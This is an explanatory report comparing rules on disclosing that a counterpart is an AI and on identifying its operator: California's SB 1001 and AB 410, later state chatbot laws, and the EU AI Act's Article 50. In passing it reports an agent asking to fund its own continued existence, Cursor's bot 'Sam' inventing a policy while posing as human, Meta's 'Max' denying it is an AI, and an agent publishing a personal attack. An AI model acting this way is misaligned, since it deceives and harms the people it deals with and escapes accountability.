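# Disclosing that a counterpart is an AI and identifying who stands behind it

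## Two different facts about a counterpart

AI disclosure means telling someone that they are dealing with an AI. Operator identification means any arrangement that lets someone learn which person or organisation runs that AI. Both have become questions of law and policy because AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, buying things and running code, now deal with strangers. California, the European Union and China all require some form of AI disclosure, and researchers have proposed several ways of tracing an agent back to its operator. Disclosure and identification concern separate facts about a counterpart, the party that a person, a website or another agent is dealing with. Someone can learn either fact without learning the other, though public debate tends to treat the two duties as one.

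In September 2026, the security technologist Bruce Schneier published an email that raises both issues, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The sender introduces itself in the first line as "an autonomous Claude instance, not a person operating one" (Claude is Anthropic's family of AI models). According to the email, the agent had a virtual server, a cryptocurrency wallet with $4.75 in it and 24 hours to bring the balance to $10. It worked under three rules: no borrowing its operator's identity, no forging documents or defeating identity verification, and no claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked. It signed the email "Tenner (the agent)".

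Anyone who receives such a message may want to know whether a machine sent it and who is responsible for it. The sender declares in the first line that it is an AI, but the email doesn't name an operator, and whoever wrote the rule about borrowed identity may have intended that. The declaration also doesn't prove that an AI sent the email. One reader commented that stories and scams in which people pass off their own odd behaviour as an autonomous model's had become familiar. Schneier replied "Possibly", and added that both of the agent emails he had posted read like AI writing.

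In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Jonas Kgomo asks both questions about a sales pitch he received by email on 8 September 2026. It came from "Christopher", and a footer attributed it to an AI agent on a platform called iLands. Kgomo wondered whether a person was using software to contact him or the software had initiated contact on its own, and who would take responsibility for the exchange if he replied. He considers a name and an AI label only the start of a proper account. He also wants to know whose authority the agent is using, what that authority permits, and how to reach someone who can stop it.

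### Four combinations

Tenner's email disclosed the AI but left the operator unknown. This is no longer rare. Tom's Guide's *This isn't a Turing test scenario*, drawing on a New York Times report, describes a researcher who heard from "Isabella Cognita", an agent running on a Claude model. It also describes an agent that asked the Oxford researcher Toby Ord to fund its continued existence, a request that makes it more important to know who is behind the agent. Agents without a known owner can do worse than ask for money. Schneier relayed in *Malicious AI* that one called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code.

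The reverse combination turned up in customer support. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported on Anysphere, the company that makes the coding assistant Cursor. Its software had begun logging customers out when they switched devices. Those who wrote to complain got a reply from "Sam" explaining that this was expected behaviour under a new login policy. There was no such policy, and Sam was a bot. The customers had known all along which company they were dealing with. What they had not known was that a machine was writing to them. (Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity, over a shopping agent that Amazon accuses of passing for an ordinary browser, has some of the same shape.)

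In *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam*, Russ Poldrack (2026) describes an exchange in which he knew neither whether his correspondent was an AI nor who was behind it. In October 2026 he received warm, fluent emails about his book from a Gmail address in the name of the bestselling author David Epstein. Epstein's office confirmed that Epstein had not sent them and that many other authors had received similar ones. This ruled out Epstein but did not identify the sender, and Poldrack could only infer from the style whether he was writing to a machine. He asked Claude for an opinion. Claude's assessment was that the emails came from either an automated impersonation or a human using a model to write everything, though none of the clues was proof.

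Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* describes a case in which the recipient eventually learned both facts. In late February 2026, the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin received an email whose sender disclosed, in the second paragraph, that it was a language model, Claude Sonnet. The operator remained unknown for most of a month, until Alexander Yue, a Stanford student who had built the agent as an experiment, came forward on X.

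| | Operator known | Operator unknown |
|---|---|---|
| AI disclosed | Shevlin's correspondent, after Yue came forward; Cursor's support emails, after labelling | "Tenner", writing to Schneier; Shevlin's correspondent, in its first weeks |
| AI undisclosed | Cursor's "Sam" | The false David Epstein, writing to Poldrack |

The best evidence that the two facts are independent comes from two of these cases, which moved from one cell to another. After the complaints, Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell wrote that AI responses in email support were now "clearly labeled as such", in a post relayed by Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. Customers learned nothing new about who ran the bot, just as Shevlin, when Yue came forward, learned nothing new about whether he had been writing to a machine.

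The practical consequences differed too. Truell said that the developer who raised the Cursor problem had received a refund. This was possible because there was a company to complain to, whether or not the AI was labeled. Shevlin knew he was corresponding with an AI and wrote back anyway. The agent never managed to read his reply, perhaps because of an error, and until Yue surfaced there was no known person to write to instead.

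### The parties behind an agent

The question "Who stands behind it?" has several correct answers. Anthropic trained the model that wrote to Shevlin. Yue wrote the 306 lines of code that turned the model into an agent with memory and web access, gave it a limited balance of credits, and set it running. Because the email named the model, Shevlin could quickly have identified Anthropic, but he still would not have known who had sent the email.

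The model developer is the company that trains the underlying model. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "developer" more broadly. There, the term can also cover whoever builds the scaffolding, the surrounding code that gives a model memory, tools and a way of planning. In that sense, Anthropic and Yue were both developers of the same agent.

*Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of that part of the EU AI Act, defines a provider as a person or organization that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A hobbyist who has an agent email strangers is therefore arguably not a deployer, though someone who also built the agent may still count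 as a provider.

Chan and colleagues use "deployer" for a different party, the entity that operates a system and serves it to users, as Microsoft does when it builds OpenAI's models into its products. If a shop answers its customers with a chatbot that a software firm hosts, the shop is the deployer in the EU sense, but the software firm is the deployer in theirs. If a rule requires "the deployer" to identify itself, which company must do so depends on the definition its drafters had in mind.

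In the everyday sense, the operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent running and can stop it. The AI Act defines the word much more broadly, covering providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes it as an "overarching category" for all the primary actors, which lets the law set common provisions for them alongside separate duties for each role. An importer is therefore an "operator" under the Act even if it has never started or stopped an agent. The person at the receiving end is not an operator, because the Act's "users" and "affected persons" fall outside its list of actors, as noted in *Actors*, an overview by the Austrian regulator RTR. The everyday sense is the useful one except where the Act itself is at issue.

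The principal is the person on whose behalf the agent acts. Often this is the operator, but if a travel firm runs a booking agent for a customer, the firm is the operator and the customer is the principal. For contracts, the principal's name may be the one that matters. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest that a link between an agent and a legal identity could serve as evidence that the agent entered a contract for a particular principal. Some agents barely have a principal, such as Yue's, which he told to decide for itself what it wanted to do.

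Which of these parties a recipient needs depends on the problem. The recipient needs the developer for a flaw that affects every agent built on a model, and probably the principal for an unpaid bill. If an agent won't stop sending messages, the recipient needs the operator or, failing that, a company whose services the agent depends on. "Who stands behind it" is best taken to mean the operator by default, because the operator chose to start the agent and can shut it down.

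Even so, the named party may not be the only one responsible. Chan and colleagues point out that when an employee uses an agent, the manager who reviews its actions and the corporation that employs them both could also bear some responsibility. In their example of a company run by agents, the minimum is one human who can answer for each agent. We also can't tell from an operator's name what the operator approved. Kgomo discusses an email to Ord from an agent presenting itself as a journalist, with a note that a human operator reviews publication decisions. As he observes, the note does not show that any human approved sending the email.

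### What a rule reveals, to whom and when

To compare the rules and proposals in this area, it is enough to know which fact is revealed, to whom, and when.

A disclosure usually reveals either that the counterpart is an AI or who operates it, but an agent identifier, a code tied to one agent, falls between the two. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues describe identifiers as showing "whether and which" agents are involved in an interaction. An identifier can show only that some agent took part, or it can single out a particular one, so that a website can recognise the agent that caused problems last week without knowing who runs it. The 2025 paper distinguishes agent IDs from identity binding, which means authenticating a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. A binding can reveal less than a name, for instance only that some real person is responsible.

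The information could go to the counterpart, a platform, a public authority or the public. In a payment, an agent identifier could be visible to the bank, the other party, the company that runs the bank's software interface, or any combination of them. An operator's identity can be restricted to authorised parties, such as those who need it for legal action. Chan and colleagues compare this with internet service providers, which can share information about their users in response to a criminal investigation.

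Disclosing that an agent is an AI may inform one audience and have no effect on another. According to Tenner's email, the agent declared itself an AI at the top of everything it posted, and websites' automated filters refused it just as they refuse bots that declare nothing. If this is accurate, a disclosure that any human reader could have understood made no difference to the platforms deciding whether to let the agent in.

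The main question of timing is whether the fact emerges at contact or only after harm. A US rule on faxes is a clear example of naming the sender at contact. Under the text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, it is unlawful to send a fax from a computer or other electronic device without marking on it the date and time, the business, entity or individual sending it, and a telephone number. The recipient learns who sent the page as soon as it arrives, but not whether a person or a program sent it. Cursor's label, also shown to the recipient at contact, discloses that the counterpart is an AI but not who stands behind it.

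Chan and colleagues sketch a case in which an agent is identified after it causes harm. A regulator receives reports that the agent is running financial scams, matches the identifier on its transactions to a record of the agent, and asks the deployer to investigate or shut it down. The victims need not have known any of this at the time. But someone had to create the record beforehand, so a rule that reveals a fact only after harm may still impose a duty in advance.

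### The 2010 Principles of Robotics

The separation between these two facts is older than today's agents. In September 2010, two British research councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, held a retreat on robotics, where people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences drafted five rules for those who design, build and use robots. The rules went online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues formally published them in *Principles of robotics* (2017).

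The fourth principle says that designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users; "instead their machine nature should be transparent". The fifth reads, "The person with legal responsibility for a robot should be attributed." The drafters also put the fifth more plainly, saying that it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot. Winfield, a co-author, gives the same wording for both principles on his blog, *The Ethical Roboticist*, and dates it to September 2010, so the two requirements were separate from the start.

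The commentaries give different reasons for the two rules. The fourth responds to a worry that once an owner has grown attached to a robot toy or companion, the manufacturer could claim that the robot has needs or desires that cost money to satisfy. Anyone who owns or interacts with a robot should therefore be able to "lift the curtain" and find out what it really is. The fifth is meant to help people stop a robot that is causing harm and seek compensation. A robot is never legally responsible for anything, so people need a way to find the human who is. The drafters thought robots should be treated like cars, for which the UK vehicle licensing agency keeps a register of who is responsible, rather than like dogs and cats, whose owners don't have to register.

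*Legal vs. ethical obligations* (2017), a scholarly comment on the principles, notes that the first four each pair a statement of fact with a rule, while the fifth has only a rule. This fits the subject rather well, because being a manufactured artefact is a property of the robot that a designer can make visible, whereas people have to assign responsibility and write it down.

The principles' wider influence is harder to establish. Boden and colleagues record that a British standard on robot ethics, BS 8611, incorporates them. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson claims that the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, are the same five in a slightly different order. Bryson helped draft the British principles, and this reading is generous because, by Bryson's own account, they dealt with weapons in a way the OECD could not.

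Chan and colleagues still use the comparison with cars, explaining identity binding through licence plates and registries. The comparison suits software less well than it suited the machines of 2010 because an agent, unlike a car, can start further agents to handle parts of its task. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no method for telling when an agent had done so.

Boden and colleagues were unsure how to put either rule into practice. They found the fourth the hardest of the five to express, and asked whether robots should carry visible bar-codes or owners should be able to look up a robot's functions in a database. For the fifth, they considered a register like the one for cars, or a searchable online licence for every robot that named its designer or manufacturer and the human who had acquired it. They added that this licence could also hold the details about the robot's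 nature that the fourth rule called for.

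## The case for telling people they are dealing with a machine, and California's law

The British principle about transparency mainly concerned robot toys and companions. In *Turing's Red Flag* (2015), the computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed a law with a much wider scope. Under it, no autonomous system should be designed so that people are likely to mistake it for anything else, and each "should identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent".

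"Identify" here means only that the system declares itself to be a machine. Walsh took the proposal's name from the UK's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. The flag warned bystanders that a vehicle was coming but did not identify its owner. For self-driving cars, Walsh suggests a flashing magenta light, or a distinctive plate like a learner driver's, which shows what sort of driver is at the wheel. The proposal does not use number plates, which can be traced to an owner.

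### Reasons for wanting to know

Walsh argues mainly that people need to know what they are facing to predict what it will do. If a car approaching a changing light is driving itself, other drivers can assume that it will stop. In fog they can follow it more closely, because its radar can detect whether the road ahead is clear. Online poker players would want to know if they were playing against a bot, because it never tires and computes odds very accurately. Walsh also cites a 2004 California law that bans the public display of toy guns unless they are clear or brightly coloured, so that police officers don't mistake them for real ones.

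This works only to the extent that machines of one kind behave alike. Even in Walsh's best example, self-driving cars, a driver needs more than the label. Walsh describes a near miss in June 2015 between two of them, one of which had apparently cut off the other, and he wants self-driving cars to broadcast their location and intentions as well as carry a label.

Knowing that a chatbot is a machine often helps people predict its weaknesses. Walsh worries about accidents when people assume a machine has human abilities that it lacks, and recalls students who quickly began ascribing feelings to a robot dog. In *Bots* (2025), its analysis of a later disclosure bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection raised the related concern that people who come to see a chatbot as human may be less careful about what they tell it.

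Another worry is that software can imitate sincerity. A warm, personal letter used to be some evidence that a person had taken trouble over it, but software can now write one to each of a million people. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, set out five rules for AI in *Point*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM. He was already pointing to bots that comment on news articles and generate propaganda, and one of his rules is that "an AI shall clearly disclose that it is not human". He meant the rule to cover both Twitter bots and poker bots, and he cites Walsh in a footnote to it.

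The philosopher Daniel Dennett put the case most strongly in a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length. He called AIs that pass for people "counterfeit people" and wanted to outlaw both making them and passing them along. He argued that they will do enormous damage to human trust even if we learn to expose them. He also feared for democracy, which depends on informed consent, because whoever controls the counterfeits can distract citizens, play on their fears and persuade them of things that leave them open to more manipulation. He added that these weapons can reproduce, unlike nuclear bombs.

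One commenter on Daily Nous thought Dennett had little principled basis for this, since his own theory of mind attributes beliefs to a system whenever doing so is useful. Another replied that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person. That reply seems right, because a chatbot can mislead people by posing as human even if it is sensible to treat it as if it had beliefs.

Dennett wanted more than a notice at the start of a chat. He called for almost indelible watermarks, devices that automatically warn of a fake, "horrific penalties" for disabling the marks, and liability for any misuse of the products. Nobody can impose a penalty without knowing whom to penalise, so his case for exposing machines also depends on identifying people.

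One can also argue that people are owed the truth about whether they are dealing with a machine, even when the lie does them no harm. Lori Wilson, the Assembly member who wrote the 2025 bill, argued that "Californians have a right to know who—or what—they are interacting with online". Walsh accepts that an AI posing as human might make interactive fiction more engaging and, more controversially, that robots posing as human might make better carers for the elderly. Someone who objects only to harm has to weigh those benefits, but they hardly count for someone who thinks the deception itself is wrong.

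An obvious objection is that scammers will not comply. The Assembly committee conceded this when it discussed voice scams. It answered that disclosures by everyone else would teach people, especially older adults, how common bots are, which is a real but modest benefit.

A notice that a machine wrote a message also becomes less informative as machines write more messages. Walsh draws a parallel with the red flag rule, which Parliament withdrew in 1896, and he accepts that society may repeal its successor too once AI systems are the norm. He adds that if autonomous cars turn out to be better drivers than humans, human drivers may be the ones who should carry a special plate.

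These reasons for disclosure don't depend on who runs the machine, a question Etzioni treated separately. Another of his five rules is that an AI is subject to the laws that apply to its human operator, so "the AI did it" has to mean that its owner, operator or builder did it. *Written Testimony of Oren Etzioni* (2018), given to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, also lists responsibility and disclosure as separate principles. The responsibility rule establishes who is to blame, but it doesn't give an injured stranger a way to find them.

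### SB 1001, clause by clause

California took up only disclosure. In 2018, BuzzFeed News quoted Etzioni's rule in its coverage of the state's bill and described two current worries: Google's new phone assistant, which could book a haircut without the receptionist realising it was software, and the bots of the 2016 election. State Senator Robert Hertzberg, the bill's sponsor, had an openly automated Twitter account, @Bot_Hertzberg, to publicise the issue. Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill, SB 1001, on 28 September 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Siri*, called it the first law of its kind in the United States and noted that an earlier version had been significantly broader.

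The California Legislature's enacted text, *Bots* (2018), defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". An account shared by a human and a program may therefore fall outside the law. "Online" means appearing on a public-facing website or application, so it is unclear whether a private email like Tenner's counts. The law also defines "person" to include companies, which makes the definition of a bot slightly awkward, since a corporate bot's posts are in some sense the result of a corporation. The drafters presumably meant human beings.

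The prohibition covers anyone who has a bot deal online with "another person in California" and intends to mislead that person about the bot's "artificial identity". That phrase refers only to the fact that the bot is artificial, so someone whose bot admits to being a bot but gives a false name for its employer has not misled anyone about its artificial identity. The words "another person" also make the law narrower than Walsh's proposal, which covers machines that deal with other machines. He wanted a car dealer's bot to identify itself as a bot even when the buyer had sent a bot to haggle.

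A person who uses a bot to pose as human breaks the law only if they do so to knowingly deceive the other party about the content of the communication. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought this wording would make violations harder to prove. Cooley, another law firm, was less sure. It suggested that a company's intent to impersonate a human might follow simply from its decision to use a bot that people could reasonably take for human, without disclosing it.

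Cooley's shortcut, however, applies only to the impersonation. Deceit about content requires separate evidence, and a bot that poses as a human shop assistant but describes the goods accurately arguably doesn't violate SB 1001. The two kinds of deceit sometimes overlap, as when a bot writes "I've slept on this mattress for a year," which is false because a bot can't sleep.

The deception must also be intended to encourage a purchase or sale in a commercial transaction or to influence a vote in an election. Cooley read both purposes broadly. A customer service bot that gently encourages renewals might fall under the law, as might bots that post about race or immigration during an election without mentioning a candidate. But the law probably doesn't cover a bot that only asks for donations, harasses someone or gets people to reveal personal details, even if it poses as a human.

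A person who discloses that they are using a bot is not liable under the section, provided the notice is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with. As Cooley pointed out, the law doesn't strictly require disclosure. Disclosure also doesn't protect against claims under other laws, so a shop whose labelled bot lies about prices can still face a claim for unfair or fraudulent business practices.

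SB 1001 covers bots on websites of any size, from a small shop's site to a giant social network, and the person using the bot is the one who may be liable. The law includes a threshold of ten million monthly US visitors, but this is part of the definition of an "online platform", which the prohibition does not mention. The term matters only in a later clause, which makes clear that the law imposes no duty on the service providers of online platforms, such as web hosts.

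SB 1001 contains no penalty of its own. Both law firms expected the state attorney general to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and thought private plaintiffs might try to sue under the same statute.

SB 1001 does not require bots to disclose the name of whoever is behind them. California does require this for a fairly similar nuisance, automatic dialling devices that play recorded messages over the telephone. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, before the recording starts, a live human voice must give the name, address and telephone number of any business or organisation behind the call, and ask whether the person consents to hear the message. The caller must also disclose whether the message uses an artificial voice. The state therefore had a model for requiring disclosure of both who is calling and whether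 the voice is artificial, but SB 1001 has an equivalent only for the second requirement.

### Three bots under the law

Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot, "Emma", poses as a human sales assistant and tells a Californian that only two sofas are left at this price, which the shop knows is false. SB 1001 applies because the shop is using a bot that passes for human and is deceiving the customer to make a sale. If the chat opens with a clear notice that Emma is automated, the shop is not liable under SB 1001, even though the claim about the stock is still false. In either case, the customer knows which shop to complain about.

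(Cursor's "Sam" would probably have escaped without any label. Sam misstated a policy, but the company can hardly have meant to deceive customers about a policy that it didn't know its bot had invented.)

A campaign bot poses as a nurse in Fresno and posts that a candidate voted to close her hospital, which the bot's operator knows is false. California's SB 1001 prohibits this, but a prosecutor would have to find the operator first, and the law doesn't help with that. If the profile clearly states that the account is a bot, the operator is no longer liable under SB 1001. Voters then know that a machine wrote the post, but not whether a candidate, a donor or a foreign government is running it, which is arguably more useful for deciding how much weight to give a political claim.

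Finally, take a bot that probes a power company's network, trying passwords and looking for unpatched machines. Because a corporation counts as a person, a lawyer could argue that the bot is interacting with a person in California, and it may well disguise its logins as an employee's. But its operator is not trying to sell anything or sway a vote, so SB 1001 does not apply. The same is true if the bot writes to an engineer, posing as a colleague, to get a password. (Laws against computer intrusion are another matter.)

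Adding sabotage to SB 1001's list of forbidden purposes would not help much, because the operator could avoid liability by disclosing that the bot was a bot. The company's security staff had very likely assumed that already, and the disclosure would not help them find anyone who could stop it.

### AB 410

Wilson's bill, AB 410, would have extended disclosure far beyond sales and votes. The California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), the bill's text as amended in April 2025, would have required anyone who used a bot to communicate autonomously to ensure that it disclosed its nature when it first communicated with a person, answered truthfully if the person asked about its nature, and did not try to mislead anyone about it. This duty would have applied without proof of a deceptive purpose. It covered accounts and applications that a reasonable person could take for human and whose output came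 substantially from generative AI. The bill's own enforcement clause would have let public prosecutors seek injunctions and a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation.

The duty to answer truthfully addressed a weakness of labels. *Bots* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, quoted a WIRED report on "Max", a Meta chatbot based on the chef Roy Choi. Such characters had "AI by Meta" beneath their avatars, along with a note that AI generated their messages. But when WIRED asked Max whether it was an AI, it replied "I'm the real deal, baby!" and kept up the denial. Under SB 1001, a company could at least argue that the label was sufficient disclosure.

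The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the bill's duty on all bots, rather than only malicious or deceptive ones, serves no significant interest and violates the First Amendment. The Assembly committee found both points debatable. It reasoned that a chatbot reciting prewritten answers passes on its programmer's speech, while a generative model's output is less closely tied to anything a human chose to express. It also noted that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements. But it conceded that some bots might follow a person's message so closely that the bill would affect that person's free speech. That concession matters because posting an operator's opinions is an ordinary use of an AI agent.

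AB 410 would have covered the AI that writes to the power company's engineer posing as a colleague, but probably not the silent probing, since nobody would mistake a string of login attempts for a conversation with a person. Although Wilson spoke of a right to know "who—or what", the bill required disclosure only that the counterpart was an AI, so an operator could have complied in full and remained anonymous.

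The bill did not pass. According to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), the Assembly approved it by 77 votes to 2 on 3 June 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 13 to 0 in July. The Senate Appropriations Committee held it on 29 August. CCIA, a technology industry association, recorded that it would carry over to 2026, but GovBuddy's bill tracker, *AB 410*, still listed it with the same committee in late August 2026. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) confirms that the legislative session has ended, so AB 410 lapsed without a vote of the full Senate. The bill had no registered opposition when it reached the Judiciary Committee, and Microsoft supported it.

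### What later state laws add

Most of the state laws since then concern chatbots that people choose to use, especially companion chatbots, which keep up a relationship with the user over many conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, counted eleven states with laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026. They found that these laws typically provide AI disclosure and self-harm safeguards for all users, with more frequent reminders and further protections for minors. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026), and California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Rest of the West*).

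These laws require disclosure, often repeatedly, whereas SB 1001 makes it an optional way to avoid liability. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any publicly accessible AI service that mainly simulates human conversation, while Washington's law excludes bots that only do customer service. National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) lists California, Maine, New Jersey and Utah as states with broader chatbot laws that are not aimed at companions. Some of the new laws also have stronger enforcement. Orrick notes that Oregon and Washington let individuals sue for damages, and Mayer Brown (2026) reports that both states' laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

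The table's entries for SB 1001 and AB 410 come from the bills themselves. Most of the others come from the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), which sorts chatbot laws by nineteen kinds of provision. None of the nineteen is a duty to tell users who runs the bot. A tracker can miss a minor clause, so "none recorded" does not prove that a law has no such duty.

| Law | AI disclosure | Duty to identify the operator |
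|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 (2018) | Optional; protects against liability for deceptive sales or electioneering | None |
| California AB 410 (lapsed 2026) | On first contact, and truthfully when asked | None |
| Maine LD 1727; Utah HB 452 | To all users | None recorded |
| New York S 3008C | To all users, every three hours | None recorded |
| California SB 243 (2025) | To all users, with three-hourly reminders for minors | None recorded |
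| Colorado, Iowa, Rhode Island (2026) | To all users, every three hours | None recorded |
| Connecticut, Georgia, Washington (2026) | To all users every three hours, to minors every hour | None recorded |
| California AB 1609 (2026) | By companies whose customer service representative is a chatbot | Certain large businesses must list contact details |

The gap in the last column has some justification. Eichen and Leong explain that all these chatbot laws put the duties on the "operator", meaning the organisation that makes the chatbot available to the public. Someone who opens a companion app has usually chosen the company along with the bot, so naming the company again would tell them little. Laws about services with users fit badly when an agent writes to strangers, who have not chosen the company behind it.

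California's latest additions do make operators easier to hold to account, though for other reasons. On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires operators of companion chatbots to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). The auditor must report to the attorney general, according to the bill summary in Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). This gives a public authority a good deal of information about known operators but does not provide a way to find others.

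AB 1609, which Newsom signed on 28 September, comes closest to joining the two duties. According to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026), companies must disclose when a customer service representative is a chatbot, and large businesses must make a good-faith effort to connect a customer to a human within 15 minutes of a request or else schedule an appointment. The contact details in the table are an additional requirement. A customer stuck with a bot like Sam may benefit more from reaching a person than from knowing that Sam is a bot.

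A Massachusetts bill, S 264, would have tied disclosure to responsibility more directly. According to Steptoe's summary, it would have required businesses to disclose their chatbots and given a conversation with one the same legal force as a conversation with an employee. Under such a rule, a company in Cursor's position might have been responsible for a login policy its bot made up. The bill failed, as did several disclosure bills in Illinois.

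## What the EU and Chinese transparency rules make systems reveal

The American chatbot laws mostly cover services people choose to use. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, also covers agents that contact strangers and the images, sound, video and text that AI systems produce. China's current labelling rules for AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. The Chinese labels carry more information than the European ones, including the name or code of the company whose service made the content, but they don't name the person who asked for it.

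Article 50 places duties on the providers of AI systems and on the deployers that use them professionally. Providers must design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI (Article 50(1)), and must mark the output of generative systems so that software can recognise it as AI-generated (50(2)). Deployers must tell people when a system is using biometric data to infer their emotions or categorise them (50(3)), and must label deepfakes and some published text (50(4)). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, gives the fullest account of these duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

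### Interactive systems

Article 50(1) applies to a system that meets four conditions:

1. It is an AI system, which excludes traditional out-of-office emails and simple rule-based replies.
2. Its provider intends it to interact, so that a person can give it some input and get a response that fits.
3. The interaction is direct, with no human in between passing on the output.
4. The other party is a natural person, meaning a human being.

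The AI can start the interaction, and a single exchange is enough, so an unsolicited email from an AI agent counts if the agent can read the reply.

Whether an AI is interacting directly with someone is the hardest condition to judge. A support worker who uses an AI tool to help write replies is still the one talking to the customer, so the customer doesn't have to be notified. But a company can't avoid the duty just because a human could have stepped in; someone must have properly reviewed the AI's answer and sent it. The agent that wrote to Toby Ord as a journalist would therefore have to disclose that it was an AI, even if a human did review its publication decisions.

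Article 50(1) covers only AI systems that interact with natural persons, so it leaves out backend calls between AI systems, including agents, if the output isn't meant to reach a human. Walsh wanted a car dealer's bot to identify itself to a buyer's bot, but Article 50(1) doesn't require that. It also doesn't cover a bot that tries passwords on a power company's network, since the bot isn't interacting with a person. If the bot writes to an engineer while posing as a colleague, Article 50(1) applies, and the provider should have designed the bot to disclose that it is an AI.

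Providers often can't predict whom an agent will meet. In that case the European Commission expects them to design and instruct the agent to disclose itself wherever it is reasonably likely to deal with a human, including one acting for a company. (The same paragraph says that agents must also disclose the person they are acting for, which Article 50(1) itself doesn't mention.)

Article 50(1) puts the duty on the provider, so a regulator can enforce it against the company that supplied an agent without knowing who operates it. When the agent is a well-known product, this is much easier than finding the person using the bot, as a prosecutor must do under SB 1001. The drawback is that someone who tells another company's agent to pose as human doesn't break Article 50(1), unless they have changed the system enough to become a provider themselves. They may still be breaking consumer or fraud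 law.

Providers don't have to tell people they are dealing with an AI when that is obvious. It must be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard from EU consumer law. A provider must first work out who is likely to come across the system, including people outside its target audience, and then how observant an average member of that group would be. The European Commission limits the exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, and so does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. A helpdesk chatbot doesn't, nor does a robot pet that looks very much like a real animal.

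Walsh thought that society might drop its red flag rule once AI systems were the norm. The Commission takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that people's general awareness of chatbots doesn't help them recognise one in a given conversation, and that the exception should be narrow because machines now write so much like humans. This seems right as long as people still deal with both humans and machines.

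There is also an exception for systems authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, such as an AI undercover agent. It doesn't cover a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public.

A provider can choose how to inform people, but several common methods are not enough on their own. A line in the terms and conditions doesn't meet the requirement, nor does metadata the user can't see. Calling the bot an "assistant" is too vague, and a banner reading "Services on this website use AI" doesn't tell people which replies come from a machine. "This system uses LLMs" fails because it describes the technology without explaining what that means for the user.

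The system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks, as AB 410 would have required in California. Meta's "Max", which told WIRED it was "the real deal", would fail this requirement even with a clear label under its avatar.

Article 50(5) sets the form and timing for all of these duties. People must be told clearly, separately from other information, and no later than their first interaction with the system or exposure to its output. This deadline applies to each person separately, so an agent that has told one employee it is an AI must also tell a colleague who takes over. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including AI companions, health or financial advice, and conversations with children.

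### Marks in the output

Under Article 50(2), providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way and ensure that people have a way to detect the marks. Correcting grammar or removing red-eye from a photograph doesn't trigger the duty, but summarising a text or replacing a face does. The duty also doesn't cover source code, messages that only machines will process, or an agent's web requests and browser actions, so this paragraph doesn't require the password-guessing bot's activity to be marked either.

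The European Commission says these duties focus on how the content came about, "not on who created the content". Under the guidelines, providers should not process information about the content's creator for marking and detection, because EU data protection law requires them to keep personal data to a minimum. They also don't have to record the content's history as it passes from one person or program to another.

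Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, set out how to do the marking in practice. They chaired the groups of independent experts that drafted the code, which the Commission published on 10 June. Companies that sign it commit to at least two layers of marking for most files:

- Metadata that records whether AI generated or manipulated the content, with a digital signature and, where possible, a time stamp.
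- An imperceptible watermark within the content itself, which is harder to separate from it.

Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Signatories must watermark text of more than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), although watermarks may be less reliable at that length than in very long text. Very short text is exempt, so a brief email from an agent may carry no mark, and the recipient would have to rely on the notice under Article 50(1).

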